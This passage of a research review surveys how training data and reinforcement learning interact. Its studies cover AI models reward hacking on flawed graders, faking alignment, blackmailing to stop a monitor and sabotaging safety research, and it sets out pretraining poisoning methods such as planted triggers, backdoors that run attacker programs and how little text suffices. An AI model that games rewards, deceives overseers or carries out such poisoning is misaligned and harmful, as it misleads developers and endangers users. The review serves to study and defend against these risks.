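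Here the reward explicitly favoured the disposition. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%.

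To test whether the conversations or the reward caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This version showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the version rewarded for the traits improved on seven, so the trait reward was essential. It probably had plenty of good behaviour to reinforce, since even the comparison model averaged 0.41 on held-out trait conversations, against 0.61 for the model trained on such conversations. Seeding adds most when good behaviour is too rare for reinforcement learning to find, which doesn't seem to have been the case here.

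Some of the gain came from the model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, versus 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, versus 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. On tests built from real user conversations, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

This method needs a judge that can recognise good behaviour, and the judge's criteria can be wrong or exploitable. It is also harder to build a judge for tasks that take an agent hours than for single replies. Starting data doesn't depend on a judge during reinforcement learning, so developers might still want it for those long tasks. OpenAI's two studies don't show which method is better, because they used different models and very different kinds of training data.

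Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the trained behaviour held up when a prompt told the models to give misleading medical guidance. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't made the model unresponsive to prompts in general.

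The researchers then used supervised training to teach models to give bad medical advice, which directly opposed the disposition. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model after reinforcement learning on traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
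| Questions about the model's goals and values | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the one trained on the traits changed much less in other areas. It seemed to resist emergent misalignment, which the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* had failed to prevent. However, this comparison is weaker than the others in the study because the model without trait training had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run with any reward might make existing good behaviour harder to dislodge. OpenAI's mid-training experiment makes this a serious possibility, since most of its chat scores improved during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

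## Training data that leads reinforcement learning to bad behaviour

Training data can also make a model behave worse without anyone intending it. Ordinary web text includes research papers, news stories and forum posts about AI systems that cheat on their tasks. If training on such text makes a model slightly more likely to try cheating, and a flawed reward function gives cheating a high score, reinforcement learning can make this rare behaviour common.

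### Documents that only describe cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested whether documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it are enough to induce it. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude. In one set, Claude tries to maximise its reward and cheats at every opportunity, while in the other it follows the user's intentions and never cheats. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, for three passes over 150 million or 92 million tokens.

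To measure the effect, the researchers gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat. In one task, the models had to write a persuasive product review, which they could make more positive by playing down reported faults. The table shows how often two of the models cheated.

| Documents | Largest model in a series | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude never cheats | 3.5% | 2.9% |
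| Claude always cheats | 9.1% | 7.2% |

The documents also changed the models' reasoning, sometimes in an unintended direction. In the largest model, the share of answers that included reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating. It rose to 2.2% after training on the documents about honest behaviour instead, probably because some of them argued that following the user's intentions is the best way to maximise reward.

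More serious cheating remained very rare. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers, then tested them on programming problems with a flaw in the grading code. The model trained on documents about cheating tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. It was the only model that succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. At that rate, the first success would take about 3,300 rollouts on average, which is few for a large training run.

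Realistic post-training removed most of this behaviour. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers reduced successful exploits to about zero. Milder effects sometimes survived, such as a tendency to give political answers that match the user's views, and they did so more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised examples come from outside the model, while reinforcement learning works with answers the model produces.

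A behaviour that disappears from tests can still affect later training. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models supervised training in helpfulness, after which none of them reasoned much about reward. They then used reinforcement learning with a flawed grader, which accepted both honest solutions and ones that met only the letter of the request. All the models cheated more, but those that had trained on documents about cheating reasoned about reward far more often than the others. This was a toy environment, though, and the documents were numerous and concentrated at the end of pretraining, whereas mentions of cheating in web text are scattered.

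### What the documents did and what the reward did

Anthropic later studied the problem in coding environments that it uses to train its products. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on text that included about 1% synthetic documents describing flaws in these environments. At first the model exploited the flaws in fewer than 1% of its attempts. The exploits earned reward, so reinforcement learning made them pervasive. The model also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded this behaviour.

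The documents mainly seem to have helped the model find the exploits. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover them without documents or hints in the prompt (Yudelson and Ivanov, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*). The wider misconduct arose during reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny (2026) note in *Shallow Beliefs* that the documents had not made the model more misaligned before that stage when they made up 1% of the training data. The misconduct also spread when MacDiarmid and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt instead of using documents.

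Jose and Stastny reproduced the version without documents using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a model could earn reward by exploiting a flaw but not by solving the problem properly. The prompt hinted at the flaws. To measure misconduct, they averaged ten scores, including how often the model used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or when the model was trained in an environment without the flaws.

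In these experiments, rewarded cheating led to the wider misconduct, and documents were one of several ways to start the cheating. But every model had already been pretrained on web text, so none of the comparisons shows what would happen to a model that had never seen cheating described.

### Exploits that models find for themselves

Models can also find exploits without any documents or hints. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested this with four artificial tasks, each with a loophole that nobody told the models about. In one task, a model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct, with only occasional audits. In another, it wrote summaries that a program scored by their word overlap with a reference.

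IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an account of the same work, explains that the models found some exploits by chance. On the self-grading task, a model happened to claim that a wrong answer was right, earned reward for it, and came to do so regularly. On the summary task, gaming the score earned reward from the beginning. Sometimes a model's ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the exploit became more common, so a developer watching only performance would have missed it. IBM Research describes the exploits as general skills that carry over to new tasks, but the paper's abstract claims only that they transfer in "structured but limited ways".

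Yudelson and Ivanov got a similar result with larger models and more realistic tasks. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in a varied set of flawed coding environments, again without documents or hints. Both models found exploits fairly easily, and after training they cheated more often in new coding environments than they had before.

How easily reinforcement learning finds exploits still depends on the starting model. Kimi was less inclined to cheat at the start than GPT-OSS, and its training was less successful, though poor training settings may also have contributed. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters hardly learned to cheat through reinforcement learning unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

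EleutherAI then gave models supervised training on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally capable of cheating, but Qwen was less likely to cheat unprompted. EleutherAI suspects that this is also why Qwen models learned so slowly from reward.

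### Why cheating doesn't always spread

Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated often but showed almost no other misconduct. Their misconduct scores stayed near zero on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding a prompt that called cheating evil and forbade it. The models cheated less for a short time and then resumed, but their other behaviour didn't get worse.

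Documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat many different tricks as a single trait, which it then associates with a malicious character. A model that finds each trick separately might learn only a collection of techniques. This would explain why wider misconduct did not appear here, but not why it spread without documents in MacDiarmid and colleagues' version with hints. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that describing the exploits in a prompt might have the same effect as the documents.

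The choice of model may also matter, although both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on narrow bad examples. An open-source reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, which included GPT-OSS models, found that cheating emerged consistently but wider misconduct did not. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggests that the misconduct might appear if the test questions looked more like the coding tasks used in training.

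### When bad examples do no lasting harm

Training on documents about misbehaving AIs doesn't always make a model misbehave. Another model in *Alignment Pretraining* was trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses the misaligned action. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action in 51% of the article questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. On the textbook questions, both chose it 40% of the time.

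After the same supervised and preference training, the model trained on bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one, but still more misaligned than the model trained on good examples. The researchers suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. OpenAI suggests something similar about its own model trained on these documents.

The order of training seems to matter. When *Alignment Pretraining* added the bad examples only near the end of base-model training, the increase in misaligned choices did persist through post-training. The study also used no outcome rewards, whereas in Hu and colleagues' toy experiment the documents had a visible effect only when a flawed reward gave the model something to gain.

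### Removing the text

The most obvious remedy is to filter out text about AI misbehaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, this helped less than adding documents about well-behaved AIs, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. The filter used a crude list of blocked terms that removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including much harmless discussion of AI, and the researchers had to repeat other text to make up the difference.

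Filtering also can't stop a model from finding an exploit by trial and error. It could delay the first success, which might be enough to prevent a very rare exploit from spreading in a short run. Filtering is probably most useful for specific information that a model would find hard to work out, such as how a developer monitors its reasoning. None of these studies tested whether filtering makes models slower to learn to cheat under a flawed reward.

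### Giving permission in the prompt

Developers can also try to keep cheating from affecting a model's character, even if the model learns to cheat. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Jose and Stastny told their Llama model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct score was about as low as in runs where it never learned to cheat.

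The post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* (May 2026) explains this with Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. The characters a model learns from pretraining include good AIs, bad AIs and, much more rarely, AIs that exploit flawed rewards but are otherwise good. Training on cheating works like evidence about which of these characters the assistant is. Good AIs in stories seldom cheat, so cheating suggests that the assistant is a bad one.

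Bayes' rule shows how this could work, using invented numbers. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that the assistant is good, 9% that it is bad and 1% that it is good except for cheating. A good AI cheats 0.1% of the time, and each of the other two cheats half the time. The first column of results shows the probabilities after one case of cheating. In the second, a prompt permits cheating, so all three characters cheat half the time. The third is without that prompt, but extra pretraining documents have raised the starting probability of the good AI that cheats to 10% and lowered that of the good AI to 81%.

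| Character | No remedy | Permission in the prompt | Extra documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2% | 90% | 1% |
| Good except for cheating | 10% | 1% | 52% |
| Bad | 88% | 9% | 47% |

When cheating is permitted, it isn't evidence about character, so the probabilities don't change. The extra documents give the model another explanation for the cheating. Further cases don't change the relative probability of the last two characters, because both cheat equally often. If this account is right, pretraining largely determines which of the two the model becomes.

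According to the post, models trained with inoculation prompts still cheat afterwards and can remain somewhat misaligned in other ways. Anthropic reports that training for more passes sometimes weakens the prompts' effect, and that it can be hard to predict which prompt will work.

The bad behaviour may also stay hidden until part of a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when a prompt asked for the answers in the format of a Python string. With the same formatting request, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

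Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with inoculation prompts. Later prompts with a similar form could trigger misconduct, even when their content was innocent or the opposite of the original. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the model trained on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. These were supervised experiments, so they don't show how common the problem is after reinforcement learning. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found something similar after reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training on chat made their model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

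### Giving permission in the documents

Developers can use an inoculation prompt only in training that they control, and only for ideas that fit in a prompt. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* therefore proposes "inoculation pretraining", which corresponds to the last column of the table. Developers would still try to prevent cheating, with the synthetic documents as a fallback. The post acknowledges that the documents might also make a model cheat earlier and more often. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal, which is to give models a harmless kind of reward-seeking that cheating would strengthen instead of something worse, such as a desire for power.

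Jose and Stastny tested the idea during mid-training, and the results were discouraging. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The trained model's answers suggested that it accepted this view. It described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debates, and rated its own cheating more positively than the original model did.

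Reinforcement learning then made the model more misaligned than if it had never seen the documents. Its misconduct score ended between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs with documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. The model also learned to cheat faster, within 10 to 15 updates in nearly every run. More practice at cheating probably doesn't explain the higher scores, because GRPO stops changing the model once every rollout in a group cheats successfully. Both versions therefore received roughly the same amount of training in cheating.

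The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and bad character instead of replacing it. To check whether documents can affect what a model learns from cheating, they wrote another 19,000 that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

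Documents may therefore be better at creating a new association than at overriding one established in pretraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues also linked unrelated traits. But Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment, and updated only a small set of added weights. More documents, or documents about the particular exploits, might work better. Jose and Stastny's results still show that asking a model what it believes is a poor way to predict how reinforcement learning will change it.

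### Confining misbehaviour to a marked mode

Developers could also teach the model that misbehaviour belongs only in a special mode. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) mark this mode with a quarantine token, a new token added to the model's vocabulary. Unlike an ordinary word, the token has no associations from pretraining, so its meaning comes entirely from the developers' documents. Developers can block the model from writing the token so that it can't put itself into the mode.

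The method has three steps:

1. Mid-train the model on documents in which AIs misbehave in quarantine mode, for research purposes, and behave normally elsewhere.
2. During later training that may reward bad behaviour, include the token in the system prompt.
3. Leave the token out when people use the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter base model, on 300 million tokens of these documents and the same amount of ordinary pretraining text. They first tested the method with supervised training on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice. Without the token in the prompt, the model gave such advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same training prompts but not the documents. Harmless features of the training answers, such as being in German, still carried over. Inoculation prompting reduced dangerous advice more than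 this method did and limited other misconduct about as well.

They then used GRPO to reward the model for giving dangerous advice. Without a remedy, misconduct became almost universal, on similar questions and in other tests. When the documents covered several kinds of misbehaviour, misconduct outside quarantine mode stayed near zero in every run. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Documents about only one kind of misbehaviour slowed the spread of misconduct but didn't prevent it. Documents in which quarantine mode only made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge often failed.

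Inoculation prompting did better than quarantine documents when the researchers rewarded the model for both giving dangerous advice and following formatting instructions. Outside the mode, the models trained on quarantine documents kept their new skill at following instructions, as intended. But they gave some dangerous advice again when the test questions included similar formatting instructions.

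Ordinary words can also weaken the boundary. The table shows how the supervised model behaves when the system prompt names a mode in plain English but omits the special token.

| System prompt | Dangerous advice | Misconduct in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the training on dangerous advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%, so the prompts' wording alone doesn't cause misconduct. A developer who tested the finished model only with the first prompt would underestimate how much it had learned. Agents often work in sandboxes, so a prompt could easily mention one by accident.

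The method also depends heavily on its settings. With 10 million tokens of documents it had little effect, and with 1.8 billion it worked less well than with 300 million. The researchers suggest that, beyond a certain amount, the examples of misbehaviour may influence the model more than the condition attached to them. Settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model failed on one with 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. Developers would therefore have to tune the documents for each new model, using flawed rewards they already know about, before relying on the method against flaws they haven't found.

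## Deliberate poisoning of pretraining data

An attacker could also poison the training data by putting text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Most research on data poisoning concerns backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. An ordinary backdoor only has to survive later training, but a more ambitious attacker could plant a weak tendency and rely on the developer's own reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

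The starting model might then show the behaviour too rarely for tests to find it. Reinforcement learning is also usually the last training stage, so no later stage would remove what it had strengthened. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO with rule-based rewards uses no human preference labels, so an attacker can't corrupt them. But these rewards still reinforce any rollout that scores well, even if it contains a planted behaviour.

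### What the attack requires

For reinforcement learning to amplify a planted behaviour, four conditions must hold:

1. The model learns the behaviour from a very small share of its pretraining data.
2. The behaviour survives supervised training, at least as an occasional response.
3. It appears in rollouts on the prompts used for reinforcement learning.
4. It earns at least as much reward as the alternatives.

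A planted behaviour would rarely take over during reinforcement learning if it only earned the same reward as the model's usual behaviour. Planted behaviours start out rare, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two behaviours are equally rewarded, the more common one increases relative to the other. To take over, a planted behaviour would normally have to succeed where the model's own attempts fail.

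A rare trigger makes a backdoor harder to find, but it also makes reinforcement learning less likely to amplify the backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the developer's prompts, reinforcement learning has no triggered behavior to reward.

### Planting a behaviour with little text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison from pretraining lasts through later stages. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then applied supervised training and DPO. They tried four attacks:

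- **Denial of service:** a trigger makes the model write gibberish.
- **Context extraction:** a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private information.
- **Jailbreaking:** a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- **Belief manipulation:** the model favours one product over another or repeats a false fact, without any trigger.

All the attacks except jailbreaking still had a measurable effect after post-training. Denial of service worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The jailbreak may have failed because the models were too weak, since the trigger often made them incoherent instead of harmful.

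An attacker may not need to poison a fixed share of the pretraining data, which would be a lot of text for a large model. Even 0.001% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 60 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

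The models were again trained to produce gibberish after a trigger. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Both behaviours are simple, and more complex ones may need more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived post-training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers would also be unlikely to strengthen gibberish.

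Planted text may never reach the model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text planted in public comment sections would do so, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of web pages. Text extraction preserved 72% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developed for Olmo 3. Together, these figures give a chance of about 0.13% per page.

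At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train R1, and this text let users bypass the model's safeguards. R1 went through extensive reinforcement learning, but the incident doesn't show whether that strengthened the backdoor or left it unchanged.

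### Surviving later training

Supervised training can remove most of a planted preference. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, base models of every size chose the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did. After supervised training, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of this effect. The two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%.

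A backdoor can be much more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into command-line agents with clean supervised training, DPO and GRPO. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and taught the models to run a program from the attacker's server when they encountered a trigger. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the largest model ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts.

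| Trigger | After supervised training | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary-looking file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found after supervised training. When the trigger was the file path, the final figure was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. One possibility is that ordinary supervised examples teach balanced comparisons, which work against a brand preference, but contain nothing that contradicts a rule about a trigger.

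Reinforcement learning barely changed the strength of this backdoor, probably because it had almost no opportunity to do so. The GRPO tasks were clean, and on test prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the attacker's program in at most 0.06% of samples. Running the program also would not have solved the tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a behaviour can be learned in pretraining and survive later training, but not that reward can amplify it.

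### When reward strengthens a planted behaviour

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) chose a behaviour that helps with the developer's tasks: asking an outside server for the answer. They added examples of it to the supervised training data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and set up a server that returned correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their answers. The researchers then ran GRPO on clean prompts with an unmodified reward.

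None of Qwen's rollouts contacted the server during the first 144 updates, but nearly all did by update 300. Haiku's rate reached about 98%. On unrelated questions, Qwen contacted the server about 20% of the time and Haiku about 13%. In repeats of the Haiku experiment with three random seeds, the rate during training reached 40% to 65%.

In another experiment with Qwen, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. A developer watching only accuracy would have thought the run was very successful. But the planted tendency had to be strong enough to begin with. A Qwen model trained on fewer poisoned examples did not learn to use the server in the same 600 updates.

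The server could also spread behaviour that earned no reward. In one experiment, it added an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, and Qwen learned to copy both. On new questions about 3D printers, the share of answers mentioning the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server added insecure code instead, the share of answers with the same flaw rose from 6% to 72% on new coding questions, counting only answers Qwen wrote without the server. Without poisoned examples, the rate stayed at 2%. This spread is a deliberate version of the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement but continued to use the server.

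The conditions favoured the attacker. The server had the answer to every training and test question, and the training environment allowed internet access. The poison was also in the supervised data, which developers usually control more carefully than web text. Lai and colleagues argue that the stage at which an attacker plants the tendency doesn't matter, but they did not test this.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of accidental seeding comes closer to the full attack in one respect, because it used documents instead of supervised examples. But an outsider could rarely supply 1% of the training text or know the flaws in a developer's own environments. Separate experiments have met each of the four conditions, but none has demonstrated the full attack, which would meet all four with a small amount of text planted in pretraining.

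It is also unclear whether poison can teach a model anything more flexible than a fixed command, a question Hu and colleagues leave open. One example would be a secret loyalty, Banerjee and Aarne's term for a persistent tendency to advance an attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger.

### Filtering data and recording its origin

If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. The documents may also look ordinary. Hu and colleagues found that prose describing the backdoor worked better than sample conversations demonstrating it, and prose gives a filter less to detect. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed strange-looking poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

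Sometimes the content of poisoned data gives almost no sign of the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general questions. They removed answers that referred to the subject, then trained other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference, even when another model paraphrased every answer or when a filter was given a full description of the attack.

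In the main experiments, however, every training example came from the biased model, and the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples. The method is therefore a greater threat to a dataset from a single supplier than to web text from millions of sources.

Records of where data came from can help even when nobody can recognise the poisoned data. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, filtering comments separately from the main text, and checking for comments that appear between one crawl and the next. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of all training data and its origin. If a model later misbehaves, such records could help its developer find the data responsible and retrain without it.

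### Testing the starting model

Sampling is a weak test for a planted behaviour, because even thousands of harmless answers can't rule out that the behaviour occurs often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor freely generated 512 texts, and only one was related to the backdoor.

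Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner searches more actively, by trying to make a model reproduce poisoned data it has memorised and then looking for recurring strings that could be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), it flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned behaviour had no trigger, although the text it elicited from each one contained fragments of the planted content.

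An amplified attack doesn't need a trigger, so a scan that finds none is little reassurance. Even when an attack has a trigger, the trigger may not be a string of text. *ToxScreen* (2026) warns that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation.

A more direct test is to run a short trial of reinforcement learning on a copy of the model and see which behaviours become more common. But the trial could easily be too short. After 100 updates, Lai and colleagues' Qwen model had not yet contacted the server.

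### Comparing behaviour rates during training

Reward can strengthen a behaviour only if it appears in the developer's own rollouts, whereas an ordinary backdoor can stay silent throughout training. The developer could therefore catch the behaviour, but it is hard to know what to look for. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on 409 rollouts from Haiku's training. It flagged 13, none of which contacted the server. They also used Claude Haiku as an auditor, and only one of the 22 rollouts it flagged contacted the server.

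Both methods judged rollouts one at a time, and a single request to a server can look like normal tool use. Counting how many rollouts contacted each outside address during each update would have been more revealing, because one address went from appearing in almost no rollouts to nearly all of them.

Developers can also make broader comparisons. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) runs a model three times on the same 100 software tasks, both before and after reinforcement learning, and measures how its behaviour differs. A language model also reads pairs of records and describes the changes.

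Other methods can reveal behaviors that researchers didn't think to measure. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that earned a small reward for each message, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into recurring features. As expected, the agents learned to send duplicate messages, but they also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

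Useful habits also become more common, so developers need to know roughly how much change to expect. Reflection AI's forecasts from a behaviour's frequency and advantage were considerably more accurate than forecasts from pass@k alone, which had a correlation of only 0.46 with actual gains. *SimHack* (2026) uses rollouts from the starting model and a few earlier training runs to simulate how the shares of correct, hacking and other answers will change. A behaviour that grows much faster than forecast would be worth investigating, but developers can forecast only the categories they have defined.

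Averages can also hide a behaviour that depends on a trigger. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen contacted the server on about 30% of test prompts that contained the trigger and on none of the others. If 1% of a developer's prompts contained the trigger, the overall rate would be about 0.3%. Measuring the rate separately for each type of prompt would make the behaviour easier to see.

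Developers can also limit what a planted behaviour can do. Without internet access during reinforcement learning, the models could not have reached the server, so they would not have been rewarded for using it. For released agents, Hu and colleagues suggest allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. None of these measures would stop a behaviour that requires neither internet access nor unusual commands, such as writing subtly insecure code.
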